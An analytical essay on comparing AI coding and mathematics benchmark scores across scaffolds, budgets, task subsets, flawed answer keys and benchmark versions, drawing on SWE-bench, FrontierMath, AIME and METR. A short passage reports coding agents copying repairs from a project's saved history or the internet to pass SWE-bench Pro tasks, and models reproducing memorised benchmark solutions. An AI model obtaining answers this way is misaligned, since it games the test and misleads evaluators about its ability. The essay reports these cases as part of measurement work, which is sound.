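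OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) names all 23 tasks that OpenAI left out, and *Introducing GPT-5* describes the other 477 as a fixed subset for all of OpenAI's SWE-bench runs. A chart that copies only the headline score of 74.9% omits this information.

Simple arithmetic limits how much the missing tasks can matter. Suppose an evaluator leaves out m of N tasks and the model solves a share s of the rest. If the model would have failed all the missing tasks, its score on the full set is s(N − m)/N. If it would have solved them all, its score is higher by m/N. For a reported score of 75%, the ranges are:

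| Evaluator | Tasks run | Tasks left out | Possible score on all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 71.6% to 76.2% |
| Epoch AI | 484 | 16 | 72.6% to 75.8% |
| Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 | 73.4% to 75.6% |

A model is unlikely to solve all of the missing tasks or none of them. If m of the N tasks are missing and the model's success rate on them would be x, the full score is lower than the reported score s by (m/N)(s − x). With 23 missing tasks, m/N is 4.6%, so GPT-5 would have to do about 43 points worse on them than on the rest for its score to fall by two points.

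Epoch AI checked its exclusions against another evaluator's results. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on the Bash Only leaderboard, and removing the 16 tasks would change that to 59.8%. This implies the model solved about ten of the 16, close to its usual rate. Epoch AI also notes that 11 of the 16 had been solved in at least one earlier Bash Only run, so most of them are solvable.

That result doesn't cover the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out. But the names of those tasks are public, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* provides task-by-task results for 134 systems on all 500 tasks. Analysts could use the names and results to calculate how much OpenAI's exclusions would have changed each system's score.

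Two scores on the same subset are easier to compare. OpenAI reported 69.1% for its earlier model o3, also on 477 tasks. That is about 330 tasks solved, compared with about 357 for GPT-5. GPT-5's lead of about 27 tasks is larger than the 23 tasks missing from the subset, so it would still have been ahead in these runs even if o3 had solved all 23 and GPT-5 none. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to verify its solutions thoroughly. Some of GPT-5's lead may depend on this prompt, but the same prompt did not help o3, so lacking it does not explain o3's lower score.

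### Scaffolds matter more than missing tasks

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The wording could mean percentage points or relative changes, but The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives the figures as points.

An earlier Epoch AI review supports reading the 11% for GPT-5 as percentage points. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) write that a good scaffold can raise performance by "up to 20%". Their three examples are gains of 8, 10 and 25 points, or 13%, 44% and 75% in relative terms, so the 20% roughly matches the point gains but not the relative ones. Even if the 11% is relative, it amounts to about seven points at a score of 75%, twice the largest error that OpenAI's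 missing tasks could cause.

GPT-5's scores from two evaluators show how to separate these causes. Vals AI used mini-SWE-agent to run the model on all 500 tasks, and it solved 345 (69.0%). In OpenAI's run, it solved about 357 tasks from a smaller set, about 12 more, so the missing tasks can't explain the whole gap. The rest must come from the scaffold, the prompt, other settings or chance.

A more elaborate scaffold can produce a lower score. In Vals AI's results, GPT-5.5 reached 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent but 76.4% in OpenAI's own Codex and 76.2% in Factory, another commercial coding agent. The Codex run cost half as much per task as the mini-SWE-agent run and took about a quarter of the time, so the model may have reasoned less in Codex. An analyst who assumed that the developer's product always gives the highest score would correct these results in the wrong direction.

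The scaffold's version also matters. The SWE-bench team warns that results from releases 1.x and 2.x of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable. Release 1.x extracts the agent's commands from its written answer, while 2.x has the model issue them as tool calls. The team also set the temperature to zero where possible in 1.x but leaves it at the default in 2.x. A Bash Only series that spans both releases could therefore shift abruptly where the release changes, even though the tasks and the scaffold's name stay the same.

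### Epoch AI's upgrade in February 2026

Epoch AI had such a break in its own data. In 2025 it ran SWE-bench Verified with tools from SWE-agent, a scaffold from the benchmark's creators. Brand and Denain noticed that some models often failed to use the tools correctly, and each failure counted as an unsolved task. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% in this setup, one logit below the 57.6% its developer reported with the Agentless scaffold.

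On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI released version 2.0.0 of its SWE-bench evaluation, with a new scaffold, new software environments and different token limits. The upgrade raised scores significantly. Models now work in a simple loop with a command line and two widely used editing tools. They can use up to two million tokens, not counting repeated text that the provider has stored. Epoch AI has seen models reach the limits only in abnormal cases, such as endless loops.

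Epoch AI re-evaluated key models under version 2.0.0, and its default chart now shows only results from that version onward. If it had kept the old scores and used the new version only for later models, the chart would have shown a jump in February 2026 that came partly from the upgrade.

The reruns measure each model's new score directly. Subtracting a fixed amount from the new scores would have taken less work, but models that had struggled with the old tools probably gained more than the rest. Because the default chart omits models without a rerun, it has fewer points for estimating the earlier trend.

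Epoch AI treats smaller updates differently. It released three more versions by early March, with changes such as a bug fix in token counting and support for Claude Code and Codex. It kept the existing scores because it did not expect any of these versions to affect them. Outside analysts can use the version numbers to tell which results belong together, but this relies on Epoch AI's judgement, rather than a measurement, that the updates had no effect on scores.

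### Flawed and leaked tasks in Verified

Eleven days after the upgrade, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to models having seen the answers in training.

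The audit covered 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that the issue never mentions. In one task, the tests import a function named get_annotation, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. Other tests check for features that the issue does not describe.

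The 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because they were difficult for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. That is still well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated eight months earlier from a smaller review.

To look for leaked answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task. All three, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the issue for some tasks. In another case, GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered a parameter from Django's release notes. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the issue did not clearly ask for it. Such knowledge lets a model pass a test that would be unfair to a programmer who had only the issue.

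Later scores show that few of the flawed tasks are impossible for current models. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in Vals AI's runs. Failing all 82 flawed tasks would have limited it to 83.6%, so it solved at least 67 of them. It may have remembered the missing details or inferred them from the surrounding code and the project's conventions, but the score alone doesn't show which.

Tasks that reject correct solutions and models that have seen the answers can distort a trend in opposite directions. Suppose 16% of tasks reject every correct solution and a model's success rate on the fair tasks rises from 70% to 90%. The measured score rises from 59% to 76%, a gain of 0.78 logits instead of 1.35, so progress looks too slow. But if newer models have seen more of the answers, their scores rise even if they are no better at programming. The net bias depends on how both effects change from one model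 to the next, which nobody has measured.

OpenAI's conclusion that gains on Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development seems too strong, given the scores for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6 was as large on Multimodal as on Verified. Memorised answers to Verified would not help with Multimodal, which a co-creator of SWE-bench wrote on Hacker News had not yet been released as open source. This evidence is limited, because the code behind the Multimodal issues may still be public and Anthropic's Multimodal results varied by up to five points between trials.

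The same co-creator considered Verified saturated at 93.9% but still useful for models that had not reached that level. That view is reasonable for measuring large differences, but Vals AI's top three scores (97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%) are within four tasks of each other. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

### Pro under different budgets and scaffolds

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. When building it, Scale AI tried to avoid leaks by taking public code only from projects whose licences discourage commercial reuse, and by buying private code from start-ups. Its staff also added written requirements to each task so agents would know what the tests expected.

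OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, an increase of 2.60 logits. The starting figure matches GPT-5's original score in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's official leaderboard. Those early runs stopped after 50 turns or $2 per task, according to the developers' notes in Ecosyste.ms' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The developers recognised that this limited the models and started new runs with a 250-turn limit and no cost limit.

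With the larger budget, GPT-5 scored 41.8%. If the series starts there, the gain to 80.3% is 1.74 logits, a third less than before. This is the fairer comparison if the 80.3% run also had a generous budget. The 41.8% run used high reasoning effort, and the earlier one may not have, but effort probably explains little of the difference between their scores. On the commercial set, high effort raised GPT-5's score only from 14.9% to 15.7%.

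The budget may also exaggerate how much harder the private code is. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 scores 41.8% on the public set and 15.7% on the commercial set, a gap of 26 points. In the leaderboard's original comparison, the scores were 23.1% and 14.9%, a gap of 8 points. The commercial scores seem to date from the early runs with the tight budget, in which case most of the 26-point gap would come from the change in budget.

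The official leaderboard still mixes settings. Its five highest scores come from mini-SWE-agent and the others from SWE-agent, and some of the older entries have the 50-turn limit. On this leaderboard, GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than its successor GPT-5.2, but in Vals AI's runs on Verified, GPT-5.2 scores 7 points higher. GPT-5.2's lower score on the leaderboard is more likely due to a difference in budget or reasoning effort than to a large decline in ability.

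The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, tested models on Pro in a single scaffold. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line. The ranking of two leading models depends on who ran the test:

| Public set of Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS, Terminus-2 | 50.5% | 56.7% | −6.2 |
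| Scale Labs, mini-SWE-agent | 59.1% | 51.9% | +7.2 |
| Self-reported scores | 57.7% | 53.4% | +4.3 |

GPT-5.4's lead changes by more than 13 points between the two independent evaluators. With 731 tasks, chance is unlikely to explain a change that large. Each evaluator ran these two models in the same simple scaffold, but their results still differed.

CAIS also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, where GPT-5.4 scored 4 points higher than in Terminus-2 and GPT-5 scored 25 points higher. The improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is therefore about 21 points larger in Terminus-2 than in Codex. The newer model may be better at working with an unfamiliar scaffold, a real improvement that a reader of the Terminus-2 series might mistake for an improvement in programming.

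The choice of evaluator matters less for some models. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, scores rose by 5.3 points at CAIS and by 6.0 at Scale Labs, even though Scale Labs changed scaffolds between the two models. Anthropic's own scores rose by only 1.8 points.

Evaluators also differ in whether they let agents look up the answer. CAIS found that agents with a command line could search the project's saved history for the later repair, or download the repaired code from the internet, so CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the history. Two runs with the same model, scaffold and budget can therefore measure different things if only one evaluator blocks access to the solutions.

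OpenAI later audited Pro as well. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). Panels of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends Pro.

As with Verified, some "broken" tasks can still be passed. The record score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks were solved and 144 were not. Even if all 144 were among the 200 tasks on the shorter list, the record run would still have passed at least 56 tasks on that list. Some flaws make tasks too easy. The engineers identified weak tests, which let incomplete repairs pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the whole set. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score.

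### Continuing a Verified series with Pro

Many developers moved from Verified to Pro in early 2026, but scores from the two benchmarks don't belong on one line. OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 on Verified in August 2025 and 57.7% for GPT-5.4 on Pro in March 2026. Joining these scores would show a drop of 17 percentage points in seven months. When Vals AI ran both models on Verified with the same scaffold, GPT-5 scored 69.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 78.2%.

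Models with scores on both benchmarks can be used to link the two scales. Opus 4.6 scored 1.30 logits lower on Pro than on Verified, and Mythos Preview scored 1.48 lower. GPT-5 scored 1.42 lower if we use its Pro score from the run with the larger budget. The three differences are fairly close, but GPT-5's includes a change of scaffold, because OpenAI ran it on 477 Verified tasks and Scale AI ran it on Pro.

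Predicting a Verified score from a Pro score depends heavily on which GPT-5 result is used to link the two benchmarks. Adding GPT-5's offset of 1.42 logits to Mythos Preview's score on Pro predicts 93.5% on Verified, close to the actual 93.9%. Using GPT-5's early Pro score of 23.3% instead gives an offset of 2.28 and a prediction of 97.2%. That prediction is 3.3 percentage points too high, an error of about 0.8 logits, which is well over half of the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

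Automated collections of scores can introduce their own mistakes. AI Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists GPT-5 Pro, from August 2025, at 57.7%. A note beside the entry shows that the software copied this score from GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, because the names are similar. The score appears seven months too early. A frontier trend includes only record scores, so it would leave out every later model until one exceeded 57.7%, and progress would seem to have stopped during those months.

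### Comparisons that hold

Which scores can share a line depends on the purpose of the chart.

| Purpose | Scores that can share a line | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Progress of models, 2025 to 2026 | Vals AI's mini-SWE-agent runs on Verified, or Epoch AI's results from version 2.0.0 onward in its standard scaffold | Leaked answers, and little room above about 90% |
| Progress of one developer | Scores from that developer on the same tasks, such as o3 and GPT-5 on 477 | Prompts and scaffolds may change between models |
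| Progress on larger repairs | CAIS's Terminus-2 runs on Pro | About 30% of the tasks are broken, and the scaffold suits some models better |
| Best available coding agent | The best product at each date, on one variant and with a stated budget | Gains from models and from scaffolds are mixed |

Missing tasks alone are rarely a good reason to reject a score on Verified. An analyst can keep a run on 477 or 484 tasks and show the range of possible scores as an error bar. If runs differ in budget or scaffold, the analyst should rerun the evaluation, because these differences have larger effects with no simple bound. Verified and Pro should stay on separate lines, with the models tested on both marked on each line.

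*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that leaderboards with flawed tasks publish their audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. If scores rise from older to newer models at similar rates on the full set and the cleaner subset, the flaws probably have little effect on the slope of the trend. This check requires results for each task, which are public for many older systems on Verified.

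Even a line that connects only comparable scores on any of these charts measures how often agents pass a project's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found, by asking maintainers, that this is a lower standard than writing a repair the project would accept. Forecasts of how much programming work AI will take over also need evidence of how often projects would accept agents' repairs.

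## Which mathematics scores belong on one line?

Mathematics scores from different years may not be comparable, because evaluators can change the problem set, the budget and the tools, and the answer key can be wrong. Problems with a single correct answer still look easier to compare than software repairs, because the evaluator checks the answer against a key instead of running project tests, which can reject a correct solution for using the wrong function name.

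FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and mostly private problems, has had all of these issues. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model can reason and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, and there is no partial credit.

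Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* give the sizes of the successive sets:

| Set | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 180 problems | None |
| Version 1, 2025 | 300, of which 290 private | 50, of which 48 private |
| Version 2, June 2026 | 295, of which 285 private | 43, of which 41 private |

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but the public did not know this at first. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known either, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

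OpenAI also has access to much of the test. Under version 1, it had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. If OpenAI's models had benefited from the solutions, they should do worse on the held-out problems, whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 52% of the others, but on Tier 4 it solved 55% of the held-out problems and 25% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on the held-out Tier 4 problems, by 50% to 18%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. These results give no consistent sign that the models benefited from the solutions. On Tiers 1 to 3, they can't show whether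 seeing the problem statements helped, because OpenAI has all of those.

### The disputes over o3-mini and o3

OpenAI announced a score of 25% for o3 in December 2024. Early in 2025 it reported that a smaller model, o3-mini at high reasoning effort, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when told to use Python. Epoch AI tested the same model in its own scaffold and got 11%. The gap between the two o3-mini scores is 1.34 logits, more than double the scaffold effect in the worked example of a false acceleration.

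The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* and the discussion below it contain much of the evidence about the cause. Elliot Glazer, then Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out there that OpenAI had published two scores for each model, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Headlines quoted the higher score, but Epoch AI's 11% for o3-mini is close to the lower one. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the difference between two of OpenAI's own settings.

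Epoch AI suggested three possible causes: a stronger scaffold at OpenAI, more computation per problem, and a different set of problems. OpenAI's results may have come from the 180 problems from November 2024, while Epoch AI used the 290 private problems in version 1.

The counts of solved problems limit how much of the gap between the scores the choice of problem set can explain. A score of 32% on 180 problems means about 58 solved, and 11% on 290 means about 32. If the larger set contained the smaller one, and all 32 problems solved in Epoch AI's run were in the smaller set, that run would have scored 18% on the 180 problems, far below 32%.

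Access to Python alone can't explain the gap either, because Epoch AI's scaffold also lets the model run code. More computation certainly played a part. Glazer had the reasoning traces from the high-scoring o3-mini run and described them as extremely long, with the model often catching its own errors and backtracking. He was fairly sure that members of the public couldn't get that performance from the model.

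In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported in December. TechCrunch reported at the time that, according to a member of OpenAI's staff, the two scores also came from different models, because the company had tuned the released o3 for speed and everyday use. OpenAI had said in December that it got the 25% with aggressive compute settings.

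| Possible cause | o3-mini, 32% against 11% | o3, 25% against about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| More computation | Confirmed by the long traces | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Different model version | Unconfirmed | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Stronger scaffold | Suggested by Epoch AI, unconfirmed | Suggested by Epoch AI, unconfirmed |
| 180 problems instead of 290 | Too small to explain the gap | Too small to explain the gap |

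Nobody has published a run that changes one of these factors at a time, so the share of each is unknown.

The measured trend depends heavily on which of the two o3-mini scores is the starting point. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in Epoch AI's tests in November 2025. That is a gain of 0.26 logits in about ten months from OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini, but 1.60 logits, six times as much, from Epoch AI's 11%. The larger figure is the better guide to progress because Epoch AI ran both tests, although it raised the token budget between them.

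### Changes within version 1

Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold on 13 November 2025 because models were running out of tokens more and more often. It reran some recent, strong models under the new limit but kept older models' scores from the old one. The series would exaggerate progress if the old limit had lowered many of those older scores, but the models that ran out of tokens were probably mostly newer ones, which reason at greater length.

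In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems. The grader had been marking correct answers to one of them wrong, so Epoch AI regraded the old solutions, and five models gained credit. The other problem had a mistake in its wording, and Epoch AI reran it only for models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. This may have widened the gap between strong and weak models, but by at most 2.1 points, the value of one problem in 48.

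Some version 1 scores also came from a different access route. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because API requests kept timing out, and the resulting 31% became the Tier 4 record. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, solved six problems (13%) on the website, where it could search the web, and six in the usual scaffold. It solved only four of the same problems in both runs. The equal scores don't rule out an effect of the route, because with so few solved problems a difference of several points could go unnoticed.

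Technical failures affected one score more. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, eight of the 48 problems hit network errors or timeouts, and Epoch generally marked such attempts wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a published score of 2%. If it had also solved the eight affected problems, it would have scored 19%. That is very unlikely, but the published standard error of two percentage points doesn't include the uncertainty from these failures.

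### The audit of 2026

Epoch AI first estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After human review, the final figure was 42%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical".

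Version 2 appeared on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems. It corrected 123 and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4.

The last estimate of the error rate is eight times the first, which shows how hard it is for people to check problems this difficult. A reviewer who needs days to solve a problem independently may confirm that the argument looks sound and miss a slip in the final number. A published error rate can therefore be badly wrong. An analyst who had corrected version 1 scores for the 5% rate would have raised a score of 40% to 42%, while the audit implies a score nearer 70%.

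### Correcting for a low ceiling

That 70% comes from a simple adjustment. Let e be the share of faulty problems, p the model's success rate on the sound ones, and q the rate at which it gets credit on the faulty ones. The raw score is

s = (1 − e)p + eq

The usual correction assumes that q is zero, meaning that the grader marks every correct answer to a faulty problem wrong and no wrong answer matches the key. Then p = s/(1 − e). If 43% of problems are faulty, a perfect model would score 57%, and a raw score of 40% is corrected to 0.40/0.57, or about 70%.

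Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* applies this correction to version 1 scores in the ECI, using error rates of 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4. If a model has scores on both versions, the ECI uses only the version 2 score.

The estimate depends strongly on q, the share of faulty problems on which a model gets credit. A raw score of 40% becomes 63% if q is 10%, but 55% if q is 20%.

Both kinds of error have occurred. In one public problem with a mistake in its statement, several models found the right answer to the question as written, but it did not match the key, which fits the assumption. Another public problem had a garbled formula, but its author said in the discussion of the FrontierMath essay that models seemed to have understood what he meant. A model can therefore earn credit on a faulty problem by guessing the author's intention.

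An older result suggests that q was above zero. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025 models had between them solved 57% of the FrontierMath problems at least once. The audit implies that about 58% of the problems were sound. If no faulty problem had earned credit, models would have solved nearly every sound problem by then, including the research-level ones. Yet by March 2026 they had solved only 20 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, and about 29 of the 48 were sound. It is more likely that some of the 57% were faulty problems on which a model had matched the answer key.

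The correction multiplies every raw score by the same factor, so it can't change the ranking of models. It does change the slope in logits, because the effect grows as scores approach the ceiling:

| Raw score | Corrected score | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.65 |
| 20% | 35% | 0.77 |
| 40% | 70% | 1.26 |
| 50% | 88% | 1.97 |

A rise from 20% to 40% on the faulty test is a gain of 0.98 logits before correction and 1.47 after. As with the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the raw scores understate progress, and they do so more for better models.

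### The same models on both versions

Comparing the same models' scores on both versions can test the correction. The table shows Tier 4 scores, with the number of solved problems calculated from the percentages.

| Tier 4 | Version 1 | Version 1, corrected | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% (6 of 48) | 21% | 20% (8 of 41) |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% (8 of 48) | 28% | 32% (13 of 41) |
| GPT-5.5 | 35% (17 of 48) | 59% | 73% (29 of 40) |
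| GPT-5.5 Pro | 40% (19 of 48) | 66% | 78% (32 of 41) |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 of 48) | 80% | 76% (31 of 41) |

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives the version 2 scores of the first two models, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gives the version 1 score of GPT-5.2. The scores of the other three models are less certain. GPT-5.5 Pro's version 1 score comes from LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the rest come from *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article in which the consultancy Digital Applied collects scores from secondary leaderboards.

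These five systems averaged 30% on version 1 and 56% on version 2. The correction predicts 51% for version 2, so it accounts for about four-fifths of the rise. Its predictions are close for three of the systems but 12 to 14 points too low for the two GPT-5.5 models.

Repairing the problems can't fully explain GPT-5.5 Pro's rise. It solved 13 more problems on version 2, and at most 12 of the 41 private problems are repaired ones. Even if it solved all 12, it must also have solved at least one unchanged problem that it had failed before. If it solved the repaired problems at the corrected rate of 66%, it got about eight of them and 24 of the 29 unchanged ones, up from at most 19 in the earlier run. Chance may explain some of the rise. The settings may also have differed, since LLM Reference doesn't record who ran the earlier test or how.

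A matched pair of scores on Tiers 1 to 3 has a similar weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10% in Epoch AI's early run on version 1, which the correction raises to 18%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* lists the same model at 25% on version 2. In the early run, interface errors caused 7% of the problems to be marked wrong, and the token budget may have been the old, smaller one.

Epoch AI describes the rankings on the two versions as similar, and in these pairs only the top two systems swap places. They are one problem apart on version 2. The AI co-mathematician also had an advantage on version 1, where it ran without the computation limits applied to the other systems.

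Digital Applied concludes that the errors affected all models proportionally, so the old test still ranked them usefully. That is reasonable for rankings, but the old scores understate the rate of improvement. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the gain is 1.01 logits on version 1 and 1.74 on version 2, so a forecaster who used the old scores would have seen little more than half of the improvement.

### Joining the versions

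Switching from version 1 to version 2 partway along a line causes the opposite error. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 40% on version 1 of Tier 4 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on version 2 in June. Joining these scores shows a gain of 48 points in seven weeks, but on version 2 the two models differ by only 10 points, or four problems. Measured in logits, about 70% of the apparent gain comes from the change of version.

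Public collections mix the two versions. LLM Reference ranks GPT-5.5 Pro eleventh on Tier 4 with its version 1 score of 39.6%, just below two models that scored 46.3% on version 2. With its version 2 score of 78.0%, it would share seventh place. Our World in Data's description of a FrontierMath chart lists 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which is the size of version 1. If the chart included version 2 scores, readers would have no warning of the change.

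The safest line uses only Epoch AI's version 2 runs. Epoch AI gives every model the same prompt and Python tool and a limit of one million tokens, and it has retested several older models. Those reruns let the line begin in 2025:

| Model | Released | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 25% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 56% | 20% |
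| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 34% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 67% | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 87% | 88% |

Models that have only a version 1 score can appear on the same chart as a separate series, showing the corrected score and its range across different values of q. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 in March 2026, which corrects to 88% if q is zero and 80% if q is 10%. At 88% it would match Fable 5, released three months later, but at 80% it would trail by 0.5 logits. Whether the frontier moved that spring therefore depends on the assumed value of q.

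Tier 4 has since stopped separating the best models. LLM Reference lists these results from Epoch AI's runs between July and October 2026:

| Model | Tier 4, version 2 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26.8% |

GPT-6 Astra missed one of the 41 problems and GPT-6.1 Sol missed none. A model with a true success rate of 93% would get all 41 right about one time in 20, so the two scores don't show which model is better. A score of 100% also has no finite logit, so an analyst who fits a line in logits has to leave it out or replace it with an arbitrary value.

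These scores are also evidence that the audit worked. A wrong answer in the key would normally make every model lose a point, so scores this close to 100% leave little room for errors in version 2. The scores of OpenAI's models are weaker evidence, because OpenAI has some of the solutions and a model that had learned them could reproduce a wrong answer. Claude Opus 5.5 comes from a company without that access, and its score of 95% leaves room for only two or three faulty problems.

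The old disagreement between OpenAI and Epoch AI has also disappeared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the model on Tier 4, the same as Epoch AI's figure after rounding. OpenAI may be quoting Epoch AI's run, in which case the match is not independent confirmation.

### MATH and its subsets

On MATH, an older benchmark of school competition problems, the choice of subset can shift a score even without errors or disputes. The test set has 5,000 problems in five levels of difficulty. Many evaluators use MATH-500, a sample of 500 of them, and others use only the 1,324 problems in Level 5, the hardest.

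Suppose a model solves 95% of the MATH problems in Levels 1 to 4 and 70% of those in Level 5. It scores 88% on the full set. MATH-500 has a similar mix of levels, so the model scores about the same there, give or take 1.5 points for the smaller sample. Its Level 5 score is 1.2 logits lower than its full-set score. Full-set and MATH-500 scores can therefore share a line if everything else in the setting matches, but Level 5 scores need their own. Epoch AI treats MATH Level 5 as a separate benchmark in the ECI.

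Even scores that share the name MATH-500 can disagree widely, as GPT-5's 84.7% and 98.9% in the audit by Reuel and colleagues did.

### AIME: contest, votes and tools

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a yearly contest for school students. It has two papers of 15 questions each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each year's contest is a different test, and a model may have seen older questions in training. With 30 questions, one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points.

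Evaluators also use imitations such as OTIS Mock AIME, a practice contest in the same format with somewhat harder questions. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* combined it with AIME 2025 and another student contest, HMMT, whose scores came from a different evaluator, MathArena. Grok 4 scored 88% on this composite, three points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Epoch AI lists both models at 84% on OTIS Mock AIME alone. Whether Grok 4 set a record in this kind of mathematics depends on which contests the analyst includes.

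The method of combining attempts matters more. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it reported 74% on AIME 2024 for single answers and 83% for a majority vote among 64 answers. A chart that compared o1's majority-vote score with earlier models' single-answer scores would add 0.5 logits to the measured gain.

Tthe use of tools can change scores by a similar number of points but by much more in logits. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o4-mini scored 92.7% on AIME 2025 without tools and 99.5% with Python, a difference of 6.8 points, or 2.8 logits. Code can replace reasoning on some contest questions, for example by checking every whole number that could be the answer. Near the top of the scale, a logit trend that mixed the two conditions would mostly reflect which models were allowed to run code.

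## Are METR's time horizons and other agent series consistent over time?

METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to those of 2026. METR has changed its tasks, scaffolds and token budgets, but it has also measured some of the same models on old and new versions of its task suite. This makes its series easier to check than most collections of agent scores.

### From human times to a doubling time

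METR's original suite had 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, and take a person up to 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that METR counts as eight hours each.

Skilled people attempted most of the tasks under timed conditions. For each of these tasks, METR took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If two people needed 30 minutes and two hours, for example, the geometric mean is one hour. METR had no reliable times for 21 tasks, so it used researchers' estimates.

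Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. METR fitted a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

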